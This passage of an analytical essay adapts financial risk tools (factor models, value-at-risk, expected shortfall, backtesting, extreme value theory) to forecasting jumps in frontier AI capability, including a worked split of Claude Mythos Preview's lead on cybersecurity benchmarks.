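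Suppose twelve benchmarks all rise by one unit a year, and models' scores scatter around each trend with a standard deviation of 0.3, independently for each benchmark. Among models released evenly over three years, any two benchmarks would have a correlation of 0.89, and the first principal component would explain 90 per cent of the variance. That is a larger share than Zhu found, even though in this example a model that beats the trend on one benchmark is no more likely to beat it on another. Among models released evenly over six months, the correlation would be only 0.19.

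Epoch AI gives the same warning about its own correlations between benchmarks. METR's time-horizon results run from GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5, and models so far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. Zhu tried to correct for this by subtracting each benchmark's linear trend over release date and fitting the factors again. In a version with three factors, the first factor's share of the common variance fell from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent. The 95 per cent interval for that drop runs from −5 to 33 percentage points, so its size is very uncertain. The eigenvalue test still found one factor, which suggests that the benchmarks have more in common than a tendency for scores to rise with release date.

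Even the adjusted factor may not describe surprises at the frontier. Developers release small, cheap models alongside their best ones, and the best ones are better at nearly everything. In March 2026, for example, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Nano twelve days apart. They differ by 10 points in Epoch AI's data, which is almost nine months of progress at the frontier's recent rate. A leaderboard with many such pairs would show a strong common factor after any correction for date, but it would mostly reflect the models' size and price.

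A tail forecaster needs to know how often a larger-than-expected frontier advance in one field coincides with larger-than-expected advances in others. None of these studies estimates that, and there are hardly enough data to try. Epoch AI bases its current ECI trend on 13 record-setting models, which give only 12 changes from one record to the next. With 12 benchmarks and 12 changes, the random-matrix bound is 4, so noise alone could produce a first component that explains a third of the variance.

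Using the correlation between score levels would give the wrong estimate of risk. Suppose four dangerous fields each have a 5 per cent chance of a leap next year. If the leaps always happen together, the chance of at least one is 5 per cent. If they are independent, it is 19 per cent. A team that assumes leaps are as highly correlated as scores will overestimate the chance of a leap in every field at once and underestimate the chance of a leap in at least one.

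### Splitting the cyber lead of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered dangerously good at hacking. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into an index, using a modified version of the method behind the ECI. On this index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same month, was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

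A factor model can split such a lead into a shared part and a specific part:

cyber lead = β × general lead + specific part

The loading, β, is the number of months by which a model should lead in cyber for each month that it leads in general capability. (Epoch did not do this calculation. It is a rough illustration that uses Epoch's two indices.)

GPT-5.5 has a general ECI of 158.7, and the trend on its release date was 160.1. The trend rises 14 points a year, so the model was about 1.2 months behind it. If β is 1, the model's 3-month cyber lead consists of a shared part of −1.2 months and a specific part of 4.2 months. This split depends on the model version, since the more expensive GPT-5.5 Pro was about 1.3 months ahead of the general trend.

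Mythos Preview's results are harder to split into shared and separate movements because Epoch AI's data contain no general score for the model. Anthropic calculated its own version of the index, largely from internal benchmarks, and found that the model was above trend. But the error bars were large, the result was sensitive to the choice of benchmarks, and the scores are not comparable with the public ones. The table therefore uses three assumed values for the model's general lead.

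| Model | Cyber lead | General lead | Specific part if β = 1 | Specific part if β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3 months | −1.2 | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Mythos Preview | 7 months | 0 (assumed) | 7 | 7 |
| Mythos Preview | 7 months | 2.5 (assumed) | 4.5 | 5.8 |
| Mythos Preview | 7 months | 5 (assumed) | 2 | 4.5 |

Because cyber and general capability have both risen steadily, a model fitted to levels would put β close to 1 when both leads are in months. That β would not show how far a surprise in general capability carries over to hacking, which nobody has estimated. The specific part is also uncertain because of the interval around the 7 months. With a general lead of 5 months and a β of 1, it could be anywhere from −2 to 8 months, before counting any error in the general lead.

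GPT-5.5, which came from a different company, was also ahead in cyber while slightly behind in general capability. Two leads in the same field in the same month suggest a second factor that moves hacking skills across developers, perhaps because they had all begun to train for similar tasks. With only two models, this could also be coincidence. A forecaster who expected only general capability and isolated exceptions would not have considered a shared cyber factor.

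The leap may have covered only part of cybersecurity. Most of the benchmarks test exploit development, or turning a known software weakness into a working attack. Much of the model's lead came from large gains on a few of them, including the newer ExploitBench and ExploitGym. Finding weaknesses is a separate skill, and in June 2026 no public benchmark for it was still hard enough to measure the best models.

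Epoch AI therefore looked at the number of serious vulnerabilities that 21 organisations recorded. In April it was 142 per cent above the 2025 average, and in May it was 262 per cent above. But Anthropic's programme offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, so the organisations may have found more mainly because they searched more. In the code library curl, which other AI tools had already checked, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. The evidence for a jump is much stronger for developing exploits than for finding vulnerabilities.

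Early comparisons had missed even the first of these. Some testers had used an earlier version of Mythos Preview that was about as good as GPT-5.5. Others had used benchmarks on which both models already scored close to the maximum, so the tests were too easy to reveal a specific lead.

### What a forecaster can and cannot get from a factor model

A factor model is useful for spotting an unusual AI model soon after its release. The forecaster predicts each score from the AI model's general capability and looks for large errors, as Ho and colleagues did with Claude's programming scores. Some large errors will occur by chance. One component leaves about 21 per cent of the variance in Zhu's data unexplained, so if scores have a standard deviation of 1, the errors have a standard deviation of about 0.45. A score one unit above its prediction is then an error of 2.2 standard deviations. In a table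 of 96 models and 12 benchmarks, normally distributed noise would produce about 16 scores that far above their predictions. The forecaster therefore needs a higher threshold for raising an alarm, or errors in the same direction on several related benchmarks.

Factor models can also fill in missing scores. A developer could estimate the result of an expensive test from cheaper ones, or use the estimate to decide which test to run first. When Zhu tried this, predictions from three factors had a typical error of 0.43 standard deviations, slightly below the 0.47 from a plain average. Ho and colleagues' model explained an average of 81 per cent of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71 per cent on those with more than 25, but they had fitted it to those same scores.

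Filling a gap this way is risky because it assumes that the part of the score specific to that benchmark is zero. If a safety team had predicted Mythos Preview's hacking scores from its general capability alone, the team would have missed whatever part of the model's lead was specific to hacking. Predicted scores are therefore a poor reason to skip a test for a dangerous capability.

Shrinkage has a similar drawback. The interval of 3 to 13 months implies a standard error of about 3 months. Suppose, for illustration, that the whole lead is specific to cyber and that earlier specific leads had a standard deviation of 2 months around zero. The usual formula for normal distributions multiplies the new estimate by 2²/(2² + 3²), which reduces 7 months to about 2. This is sensible when most large estimates are measurement error, but if real leaps are more common than a normal distribution allows,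 it will hide some of the cases a safety team most needs to notice.

A factor model cannot detect a factor that has not yet affected any scores. OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, in September 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has grown by 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 for models without reasoning training. A factor model fitted in August 2024 could not have included a reasoning factor, because public models did not yet differ much on it. A forecaster would have had to learn about the new method from another source, such as published research or people inside the companies.

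Loadings can also change. When developers start training for the skills a benchmark tests, its scores may rise without the general improvement that used to accompany such rises. As the best AI models approach the maximum score, the benchmark's loading among them falls towards zero. A forecaster can refit the factor model as new scores arrive, but each refit needs enough recent AI models to outweigh the old ones. Epoch AI now publishes separate indices for software engineering and mathematics alongside the general ECI, which should make leads specific to those fields easier to track.

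## Value-at-risk and expected shortfall for capability forecasts

A factor model can separate a surprise into shared and specific parts, but it doesn't estimate the probability of a large surprise next year. A safety team that must finish its safeguards before next year's models arrive might accept a 5 per cent risk of being late. It then needs to know the capability level that the frontier has a 5 per cent chance of passing by the end of the year. That level is a value-at-risk, applied to gains instead of losses.

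### Definitions for the upper tail

Let X be the frontier's gain over a period, and let F(x) be the probability that the gain is x or less. At a confidence level p, such as 95 per cent,

VaR(p) = F⁻¹(p)

ES(p) = the average of X in the cases where X exceeds VaR(p)

F⁻¹ is the quantile function, which turns a probability into the corresponding gain. Campbell (2005), in *A Review of Backtesting and Backtesting Procedures*, puts a minus sign in front of it because banks start from profits and quote losses as positive numbers. Campbell also makes F depend on what the bank knows on the day of the forecast. A forecaster of AI capability should likewise change the threshold after a surprising release.

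Because the frontier cannot fall, the chance that it passes a level during the year equals the chance that it is above that level at the end. For a share price, the chance of a breach during the year is higher than the chance of being below the danger level at the end, because the price can drop below that level in March and recover by December. A forecast that gives, for each date, the level that the frontier has a 5 per cent chance of passing therefore also gives, for each level, the date by which the frontier has a 5 per cent chance of passing it.

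### Three ways to estimate the threshold

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of regulators and central banks, sets international standards for banks. Its *Internal models approach* allows supervisors to accept historical simulation, Monte Carlo simulation or other analytical methods, including the parametric method, which is the simplest.

An analyst using the parametric method assumes a shape for the distribution and estimates its parameters from data. Epoch AI publishes the release date and ECI score of each frontier model. The frontier's half-yearly gains from July 2023 to June 2026, calculated from these data, are 0, 3.8, 12.7, 4.8, 7.6 and 7.4 points. Their mean is 6.0 and their standard deviation is 4.3, so a normal distribution puts the 95 per cent threshold at 6.0 + 1.645 × 4.3, or about 13 points. Six observations are too few to estimate the mean and standard deviation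 precisely, and the standard correction for this raises the threshold to about 15. The normal shape is also wrong, since it gives an 8 per cent chance that the frontier will fall.

Historical simulation doesn't assume a shape for the distribution. A bank applies each past daily market move to today's portfolio and sorts the results. With 250 days, the 99 per cent VaR lies between the second and third largest losses. With only six half-years, a forecaster can do no better than use the largest gain, 12.7 points. If half-years are independent and drawn from the same distribution, the next one has a one in seven chance of exceeding that gain, so 12.7 points is closer to an 86 per cent threshold than a 95 per cent one. The forecaster would need 19 half-years of data for the chance of exceeding the largest gain to fall to 5 per cent.

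Banks have a similar problem with long periods. The Basel Committee's *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2013) notes that 100 separate one-month returns require more than eight years of data, and it lets banks use overlapping periods instead. Starting a new half-year window every month would give an AI forecaster 31 windows instead of six, but the extra windows mostly count the same events again. The three largest gains, all 12.7 points, come from the same two releases, OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024 and o1 that December.

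A Monte Carlo estimate uses a model of how the frontier moves, run many times with random inputs. Each run might draw a rate of progress, some ordinary scatter, and occasionally a jump. After 100,000 runs, the 5,000th largest gain is the 95 per cent VaR, and the average of the 5,000 largest is the ES. The method is attractive because it works with any amount of data, but this is also dangerous because the analyst has to guess the frequency and size of jumps. More runs reduce the sampling error but not the error from those guesses.

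### A worked forecast for one year

Ho and colleagues estimate a trend of 0.55 units a year, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Only these three numbers are theirs; the rest is an illustration. If the uncertainty is roughly normal, the interval implies a standard error of 0.056. If uncertainty about the rate is also the only source of risk, the 95 per cent VaR of next year's gain is 0.55 + 1.645 × 0.056 = 0.64 units, and the ES is 0.55 + 2.06 × 0.056 = 0.67.

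Suppose each year also has a 3 per cent chance of a jump worth an extra 1.0 unit, nearly two years of ordinary progress. Jumps then make up three of the five percentage points beyond the threshold, and ordinary years make up the other two. Ordinary years exceed 0.66 about 2 per cent of the time, so the VaR rises only from 0.64 to 0.66. The ES rises far more, to 1.20, because three-fifths of the cases beyond the threshold now have an average gain of 1.55, while the other two-fifths average 0.69.

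If the jump were worth 2.0 units instead of 1.0, the VaR would still be 0.66, while the ES would rise to 1.80. The VaR can also change abruptly. If the chance of a jump is 6 per cent instead of 3, the worst 5 per cent of cases are all jumps and the VaR rises to 1.50. Keeping the chance at 3 per cent but moving to a 97.5 per cent threshold has the same effect. Nobody can estimate the yearly chance of a jump well enough to tell 3 per cent from 6, so the VaR is nearly useless by itself when that chance is close to the tail probability.

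The example omits error in measuring today's frontier and treats the size of the jump as known. It also uses the published interval without adjustment, although each frontier score is a running record and so depends on the one before.

The most serious omission is the ordinary scatter of yearly gains around the average rate. A standard error measures uncertainty about the average, but a single year's gain can differ from that average by much more. The six half-year gains suggest a yearly scatter of about 6 ECI points, or 0.25 units, if half-years are independent.

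| Sources of risk included | 95% VaR | 95% ES |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain rate only | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Uncertain rate and 3% chance of a jump | 0.66 | 1.20 |
| Uncertain rate and yearly scatter | 0.98 | 1.09 |
| All three | 1.07 | 1.40 |

Scatter raises the VaR much more than the jump does. The scatter estimate of 0.25 is rough because it is based on only six observations, and its 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.16 to 0.62. The observations also cover the period in which reasoning models arrived, so some of the measured scatter may be a trend break or a jump. If so, the last row counts the same risk twice.

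The trend break also affects the first row. Ho and colleagues fitted a faster rate of 0.689 units a year after April 2024. If that rate is right and continues, the frontier will rise by more than 0.64 units, the supposed 5 per cent level, in a typical year. The evidence so far is mixed. The ECI frontier rose by 20 points (0.84 units) in the year to September 2025, but by only 12.5 points (0.52 units) between GPT-5's release in August 2025 and the start of August 2026.

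The square-root-of-time rule that banks usually apply to longer forecasts holds only for independent scatter, whereas an error in the rate grows in proportion to time. Between a one-year and a three-year forecast, the standard error from the rate triples, from 0.056 to 0.17 units, while the scatter grows from 0.25 to 0.44.

### Coherence and the change in the Basel rules

*Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) proposed four properties that a sensible risk measure should have, and called measures with all four "coherent". If one portfolio always does at least as badly as another, its measured risk should be at least as high. Doubling every holding should double the risk. Adding a sum of cash should reduce the risk by that sum. The risk of two portfolios together should never exceed the sum of their separate risks, a property called subadditivity.

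VaR is not always subadditive, meaning that the VaR of a portfolio can exceed the sum of the VaRs of its parts. Take two independent loans, each with a 4 per cent chance of losing $100. The 95 per cent VaR of each is zero, because the chance of a loss is below 5 per cent. But the chance that at least one defaults is 7.8 per cent, so the VaR of the pair is $100. The ES of each loan is $80 and that of the pair is about $103, below the sum of $160. Heath, in a talk called *Coherent Measures of Risk*, warned that VaR can therefore discourage diversification. How often this happens in practice is disputed. *Subadditivity re–examined* found, from theory and simulations, that VaR is subadditive in most practical applications, and concluded that coherence alone is no reason to adopt a more complicated measure.

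The same can happen when a developer sets a separate threshold for each dangerous field. If each field has a small, independent chance of a leap, every field's team could correctly report that its 95 per cent threshold includes no leap, even though the chance of a leap in at least one field may be well above 5 per cent. The rest of the theory applies less well because it assumes that risks can be added in a common unit, and a gain in hacking can't be meaningfully added to a gain in biology.

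Bank regulators switched from VaR to ES for a more practical reason. Banks' capital had proved insufficient in the financial crisis, and in its 2013 proposals the Basel Committee objected that VaR does not measure the size of losses beyond the threshold ("tail risk") and gave banks an incentive to take on that risk. It decided to replace 99 per cent VaR with 97.5 per cent ES, and Basel Committee (2016) confirmed the change. For a normal distribution the two measures are nearly equal, at 2.33 and 2.34 standard deviations, but ES is higher when the tail is fat. The Committee also expected ES to be more stable and often less sensitive to single extreme observations.

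ES is harder to check than VaR. An analyst can check VaR forecasts by counting how many outcomes exceed them, but checking ES forecasts requires enough of these rare cases to calculate an average. ES is also harder to score. VaR forecasts can be scored with a penalty that a forecaster minimises, in expectation, by reporting the true threshold. At the 95 per cent level, the penalty is 19 points for each unit by which the outcome exceeds the forecast and 1 point for each unit by which it falls short. In 2011, Tilmann Gneiting showed that no such penalty exists for ES alone, although later work found penalties that score VaR and ES together.

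### How banks check their forecasts

Backtesting compares past forecasts with what happened. The Basel Committee set out its method in *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996). Banks now calculate capital from ES, but they still test their bank-wide models with one-day 99 per cent VaR over 250 trading days, under the backtesting chapter of the Committee's *Internal models approach*.

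If the forecasts are right, about 2.5 of the 250 losses should exceed the threshold. Kupiec (1995), in *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models*, devised a test of whether the actual number is too far from the expected one. With T forecasts, I exceedances, a stated rate a and an observed rate â = I/T, the statistic is

2 ln[((1 − â)/(1 − a))ᵀ⁻ᴵ × (â/a)ᴵ]

The test statistic is zero when the observed exceedance rate equals the stated one. If the forecasts are right and the sample is large, it exceeds 3.84 only about 5 per cent of the time. Eight exceedances in 250 days give a value of 7.7, which is strong evidence that the bank is understating its risk.

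The test misses many bad models even with a year of daily data. According to Kupiec's figures, reported by Campbell, an analyst who rejects models at eight exceedances has a 65 per cent chance of catching a bank whose losses exceed its supposed 1 per cent threshold on 3 per cent of days. A second year of data raises the chance to about 90 per cent.

Campbell adds that exceedances should be independent of each other. Four in a row would suggest that the bank is adjusting too slowly to a change in the market, even if the yearly total looks acceptable. An AI forecaster who kept using an old rate of progress after a trend break would produce the same kind of cluster.

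Supervisors use a simpler rule called the traffic light. Up to four exceedances in 250 days put a bank's model in the green zone, five to nine in the amber zone, and ten or more in the red. The number of exceedances determines a multiplier on the bank's capital requirement, from 1.50 in the green zone to 2.00 in the red.

A table of probabilities in the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* shows why there are three zones. An accurate 99 per cent model has a 10.8 per cent chance of five or more exceedances in 250 days, while a model whose threshold really covers only 97 per cent of days has a 12.8 per cent chance of four or fewer. No single cut-off keeps both errors rare, so the amber zone is for results that could come from either kind of model. Increases in the multiplier are meant to restore the intended coverage. Five exceedances imply 98 per cent coverage,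 and the multiplier rises by 13 per cent, about the increase needed to return to 99 per cent under a normal distribution.

A safety team could easily adopt that last idea by deciding in advance how much to widen its margin after each exceedance, but the statistical test is much harder to adopt.

### Too few windows to check an AI forecast

A 95 per cent threshold over half-year windows should produce one exceedance every ten years. Collecting 250 such windows would take 125 years.

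Under the Committee's guidance for other sample sizes, amber begins at the number of exceedances where the cumulative probability under an accurate model reaches 95 per cent, and red where it reaches 99.99 per cent. For ten half-year windows and a 95 per cent threshold, zero or one exceedance is green, two or three are amber, and four or more are red. But if outcomes actually exceeded a forecaster's threshold 20 per cent of the time, four times the stated rate, the forecaster would still have a 38 per cent chance of a green result after five years.

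A perfect record proves little more. Ten clean windows in a row cannot rule out a true exceedance rate of 26 per cent at the usual standard, because they would still happen 5 per cent of the time at that rate. Ruling out rates above 5 per cent would take 59 clean windows, or almost 30 years. Campbell points out that Kupiec's formula is undefined when there are no exceedances, because it includes the logarithm of zero. Campbell's alternative is to divide the gap between the observed and stated rates by its standard error. For ten clean windows this gives −0.73, which is no evidence either way.

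Banks avoid part of this problem by testing one-day forecasts, even though their capital has to cover longer periods. Shorter windows would not help much with AI. The ECI frontier did not move in 19 of the 36 months from July 2023 to June 2026, and accurate forecasts of monthly gains would not show that forecasts of half-yearly gains are accurate too.

Measurement error can also make it unclear whether a model has exceeded a threshold. The 90 per cent interval for Claude Fable 5, the frontier model in June 2026, runs from 159.3 to 165.8 points. If the threshold had been 161, nobody could have said with confidence whether the model had passed it.

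Lower thresholds allow a forecast to be tested sooner. A forecaster could state the levels that the frontier has a 50, 20 and 5 per cent chance of passing, and count the exceedances of each. Over ten windows, the frontier should pass the 50 per cent level about five times, which is enough to expose a badly placed forecast. This would not test the tail directly, because a forecaster can be right about typical half-years and wrong about rare ones. But there is little reason to trust a forecaster about the extremes if they get the middle of the distribution wrong.

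### The forecast from September 2024

Ho and colleagues report one backtest of their trend. They extrapolated the frontier in a straight line from the start of September 2024 and compared the result with the models released over the following year. The forecast was slightly too low. Every model that advanced the frontier after the cut-off was a reasoning model, such as o1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Ho and colleagues chose the date because reasoning models were just arriving then, and they call the choice "maximally pessimistic" in some sense.

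A small miss on such a hard date is mildly encouraging for the trend. But the check used a central line, not a 5 per cent threshold, so it doesn't test a tail forecast. Even a perfect central forecast is too low about half the time.

The size of the miss also depends on how much history the forecaster uses. After extending the ECI back to December 2021, Epoch AI put the frontier's pace at about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. A forecaster who had expected another 8 points from September 2024 would have seen 20, which would have exceeded even a 95 per cent threshold set at double the expected gain. The comparison uses scores that Epoch revised later, so it only roughly shows what a forecaster could have concluded at the time.

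In its 2026 study of acceleration, Epoch AI tested many more forecasts. For the ECI, it fitted eight curves to data up to June 2024, measured how far each was from the later scores, then added one observation and repeated the process. Its main measure was the typical error over the next six months. Separate straight lines for reasoning and other models were the most accurate approach on three of its four metrics, although a forecaster in June 2024 could not yet have drawn the line for reasoning models. The study does not count how often progress exceeded a tail threshold. Epoch could add such a count by attaching a 95 per cent threshold to each forecast, but forecasts made a few weeks apart share most of their outcomes and would not count as separate tests.

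### A capability threshold is not a loss

A bank's VaR and the capital that protects the bank are both measured in money. If the VaR estimate rises by $10 million, the rules determine how much more capital the bank must hold. There is no agreed way to calculate how much harm a gain in AI capability would cause, or how many weeks of safety work would offset it. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear what a capability score of 3 means. Their index omits speed and price, which both affect how many people can use a model and for what. Benchmark conditions also often differ from those in real products.

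The missing function affects ES far more than VaR, because ES depends on the scale. In the worked example with a 3 per cent chance of a jump, the ES was 1.20 units. By Ho and colleagues' conversion, a gain of that size multiplies the time horizon by 85. Converting each case before averaging gives a factor of about 190. If harm rose in proportion to the time horizon, the larger factor would be correct. If harm depended only on whether models could complete one dangerous task, the team would need only the probability of models reaching the capability level that task requires.

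The most defensible way for a safety team to use these tools is therefore to define a capability level by what a model at that level could do, such as developing working attacks on well-defended software without help, and to estimate the chance that the frontier will pass that level by a given date. The team can then use ES to judge how far past the level its safeguards should still work, provided it states the unit and the jumps it assumes. Defining the level requires evidence from outside the index, because two models with the same ECI score can differ widely in hacking ability.

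## Fat tails and the estimation of extremes from few cases

The worked forecast in the last section gave every jump the same size, 1.0 unit, because nothing in the capability data shows how large a jump can be. The expected shortfall depended heavily on that guess. Insurers and flood engineers have the same difficulty when they plan for an event larger than any on record, and they usually turn to extreme value theory. They estimate how fast probability falls with size among the largest events they have seen, then assume the same pattern holds for larger ones. *Bridging Heavy Tails and Artificial Intelligence* (de Carvalho and Richards, 2026), written by the editors of a journal issue on the subject, describes this theory and AI research as only just beginning to meet after almost a century of separate development.

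### The tails of asset returns

A distribution has a power-law tail, also called a Pareto tail, if for large x

P(X > x) ≈ Cx^(−α)

Here C is a constant and α is the tail index. With an index of 3, doubling the size of an event divides its probability by 8. Under a normal distribution, going from three standard deviations to six divides the probability by more than a million.

The mean is finite only if the index α is above 1, and the variance only if α is above 2. An analyst can always calculate a standard deviation from a sample, but if the true variance is infinite, the result does not converge as the sample grows, because each new record loss pushes it up again.

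According to *Empirical Distributions of Log-Returns*, Mandelbrot and Eugene Fama presented evidence in the early 1960s for a tail index of about 1.7, which would make the volatility of asset returns infinite. Larger samples later gave higher estimates. In *Inverse Cubic Law for the Distribution of Stock Price Variations*, Gopikrishnan, Meyer and colleagues estimated indices of 3.1 for gains and 2.84 for losses, using about 40 million five-minute returns on the 1,000 largest American companies from 1994 and 1995. The power law fitted returns from two to a hundred standard deviations. LeBaron (2008), in *Robust Properties of Stock Return Tails*, also found indices close to 3 in daily returns on a few shares from 1926 to 2004.

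A tail index near 3 is common but not universal. *Empirical properties of asset returns* (Cont, 2001) lists "stylised facts", regularities that recur across markets and periods, including a tail index between two and five for most data sets. Cont adds that the exact form of the tail is hard to determine (in a passage reproduced on the web page *Stylized Facts*). The review *Financial Return Distributions* (2021) concludes that the "inverse cubic law" is not a law, citing assets with quite different indices and some with no power-law tail.

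Another of Cont's facts is that the sizes of returns are correlated from one day to the next, though the returns themselves are almost uncorrelated, so big moves tend to follow big moves. This volatility clustering may explain much of the fat tail. *Scaling and shape of financial returns distributions* (2025) argues that returns are roughly normal at any given level of volatility, and that the power law comes from changes in that level. Suppose each day's return is normal, with volatility of 1 per cent on nine days out of ten and 3 per cent on the tenth. Moves of more than 5 per cent are then about fifty times as common as under a single normal distribution with the same overall volatility.

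### Fitting a curve to the extremes

Extreme value theory rests on two related theorems. The first, the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, is about the maximum of many independent draws from one distribution. If that maximum, suitably rescaled, settles into any stable shape as the number of draws grows, the shape must belong to a single family called the generalised extreme value distribution. The second is about all the draws above a high threshold u. For most common distributions, the amount y by which they exceed u approximately follows the generalised Pareto distribution:

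P(X > u + y, given X > u) = (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ)

β sets the scale and ξ the shape. When ξ is positive, the tail is a power law with an index of 1/ξ. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes the exponential e^(−y/β), and when it is negative, there is a largest possible value.

The peaks-over-threshold method applies this. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 daily losses exceed 2 per cent, and an analyst fits β = 0.8 per cent and ξ = 1/3 to them. The chance of a loss beyond any higher level is 0.05 (the share above the threshold) times the value from the formula, so the loss with a one in a thousand chance of being exceeded is 8.4 per cent. If ξ were 0 and β were unchanged, it would be 5.1 per cent.

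If the analyst already believes that the tail is a power law, the Hill estimator is simpler. Take the k largest observations and the next one down, which serves as the threshold. Then

α̂ = 1 / (average of ln(observation ÷ threshold) over the k largest)

If the extremes are typically about 40 per cent above the threshold, the average logarithm of their ratio to the threshold is about one third, and the Hill estimate of the tail index is about 3. The Hill estimator always gives a finite index, even for data from a normal distribution, so a finite estimate is not evidence that the tail is fat.

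Both methods require a choice of threshold. If it is too low, ordinary observations distort the estimate, and if it is too high, few data remain. Analysts often plot the estimate against k, the number of largest observations used, and look for a flat stretch, but *Threshold Selection* (2019) calls such plots subjective. It also finds no theoretical basis for the usual rules of thumb, which set k to 10 per cent of the sample size or to its square root. Drees, de Haan and Resnick (2000), in *How to Make a Hill Plot*, show that the standard plot is less revealing than an alternative unless the data come from an exact Pareto distribution.

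The observations should also be independent and come from the same distribution. Jondeau and Rockinger (2003) warn that estimates of the index are likely to be severely biased otherwise. They describe a remedy from Alexander McNeil and Rüdiger Frey, which is to fit a model of changing volatility, divide each return by that day's estimated volatility, and study the tail of the rescaled returns. This requires a long series because the analyst has to estimate both the volatility model and the tail.

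### Ten extremes are not enough

The standard error of the Hill estimate is roughly α̂/√k. With ten extremes and an estimate of 3, the standard error is 0.95, so the 95 per cent interval runs from about 1.1 to 4.9. An exact formula for a true power law gives 1.4 to 5.1. Both intervals include 2, so the analyst cannot rule out infinite variance.

| Tail index | Chance of exceeding twice the threshold | Chance of exceeding five times the threshold | ES as a multiple of VaR |
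|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 47% | 17% | 11 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 0.8% | 1.5 |
| 4.9 | 3.3% | 0.04% | 1.26 |

The table gives chances for an outcome that has already passed the threshold. All three rows are compatible with the same ten observations, yet the chance of an event five times the threshold varies more than 400-fold across them.

If the estimated tail index is 3, ruling out a true index of 2 would take about 35 extreme observations. If those are the top 5 per cent of the data, the full sample must contain 700 observations. A bank collects that many daily returns in under three years, but a forecaster who measures gains in AI capability every six months would need 350 years.

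The six half-yearly gains in the ECI frontier show how little can be learned now. In descending order they are 12.7, 7.6, 7.4, 4.8, 3.8 and 0 points. The Hill estimate is 3.5 from the two largest, 1.6 from the three largest and 1.4 from the four largest. The square-root rule would select two, and the exact interval around that estimate runs from 0.4 to 9.8. (These are illustrative calculations on Epoch AI's scores, and nobody should use any of the three estimates.)

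### What a small sample leaves out

Nassim Taleb argues in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) that fat tails can bias an estimate as well as widen its interval. A sample from a fat-tailed distribution usually contains too few extreme events, so its average tends to understate the true mean. If losses follow a power law with an index of 1.5, for example, the largest tenth contribute 46 per cent of the mean, and a forecaster with a sample of ten losses has a 35 per cent chance of seeing none of them.

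Taleb proposes estimating the shape of the tail first, then calculating the mean from the fitted curve and ignoring the sample average. He calls the result the "shadow" mean. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) applies this method to deaths in war, where the shadow standard deviation was almost three times the sample standard deviation.

The warning is sound, but the remedy needs a tail index, which a small sample cannot provide. Cirillo and Taleb also had a natural limit, because a war cannot kill more people than are alive, and this makes every average finite, however fat the tail looks below the limit. Nobody knows of a comparable limit for next year's gain in AI capability. A thin tail would also produce a calm history, so the fact that a fat tail can exist without showing up in the record is no reason to believe there is one.

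A rough guess about the tail can still be better than none. The guide *Forecasting extreme outcomes* uses the example of human height, which follows a normal distribution only within two or three standard deviations of the mean. Someone who extends the normal curve further will underestimate how tall the tallest people are. The guide suggests keeping the normal curve for ordinary outcomes and attaching a Pareto tail beyond a chosen point.

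The earlier AI forecast used a mean yearly gain of 0.55 units and a scatter of 0.25. Under a normal curve, the chance of a gain above 2.1 units is about one in 3.5 billion. If a Pareto tail replaces the normal curve above 1.05 units, two standard deviations above the mean, the chance is 0.28 per cent for a tail index of 3, 1.1 per cent for an index of 1.1 and 0.08 per cent for an index of 4.9. The forecaster cannot choose between the three Pareto estimates, and all of them assume a fat tail from the start. But any of them is a more sensible basis for planning than the normal estimate, which requires near-certainty about the shape of the distribution that six observations cannot justify.

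### Fat in hours, thin in index units

Whether AI progress has a fat tail depends on the unit. Suppose the gain on the index of Ho and colleagues has an exponential tail, so that the chance of a gain above x falls as e^(−λx). This is not a fat tail in the power-law sense, and all its averages are finite. By Ho and colleagues' conversion, a gain of x multiplies the time horizon by e^(3.69x). The multiple exceeds m when the gain exceeds ln(m)/3.69, so

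P(multiple > m) ∝ e^(−λ ln(m)/3.69) = m^(−λ/3.69)

This is a Pareto tail with an index of λ/3.69, a simple result that Ho and colleagues do not derive. For an exponential tail, 1/λ is the average amount by which gains exceed any threshold. If that average is 0.1 units, the index for time horizons is 2.7, similar to the index for shares. If it is 0.25 units, the index is 1.08, so the variance is infinite and the mean is only just finite. Above 0.27 units, the mean is also infinite.

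The ECI frontier gained an average of 6 points, or about 0.25 units, per half-year. A forecaster who fitted an exponential distribution to those gains would therefore describe the risk as mild in index units and almost unmanageable in hours, even though both descriptions would come from the same forecast, with the same chance of crossing any given danger level.

Financial returns are already measured on a log scale, and they still have a power-law tail. The equivalent in AI would be a power-law tail in index units. The expected multiple of the time horizon would then be infinite for any tail exponent, because the multiple grows exponentially with the index, faster than any power law falls. Calling AI progress "fat-tailed" is therefore ambiguous without a unit, because a fat tail in the index is a much stronger claim than a fat tail in hours.

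The factor of 3.69 is an average over the models that Ho and colleagues used. Nguyen and Fithian found that the relation between human time and difficulty bends below 30 minutes, so a single factor cannot be right for tasks of every length. A tail index also describes extremely long horizons, where there are no tasks to measure.

### The frontier produces too many records

The frontier is a running maximum, so the theorem about maxima might seem to apply to it. Counting records is a simple check. If models were independent draws from one fixed distribution, each of the first k would be equally likely to be the best, so the kth would set a record with probability 1/k. The expected number of records in 100 draws is

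1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 5.2

The result is the same for any continuous distribution. A fat tail makes the records larger but no more frequent.

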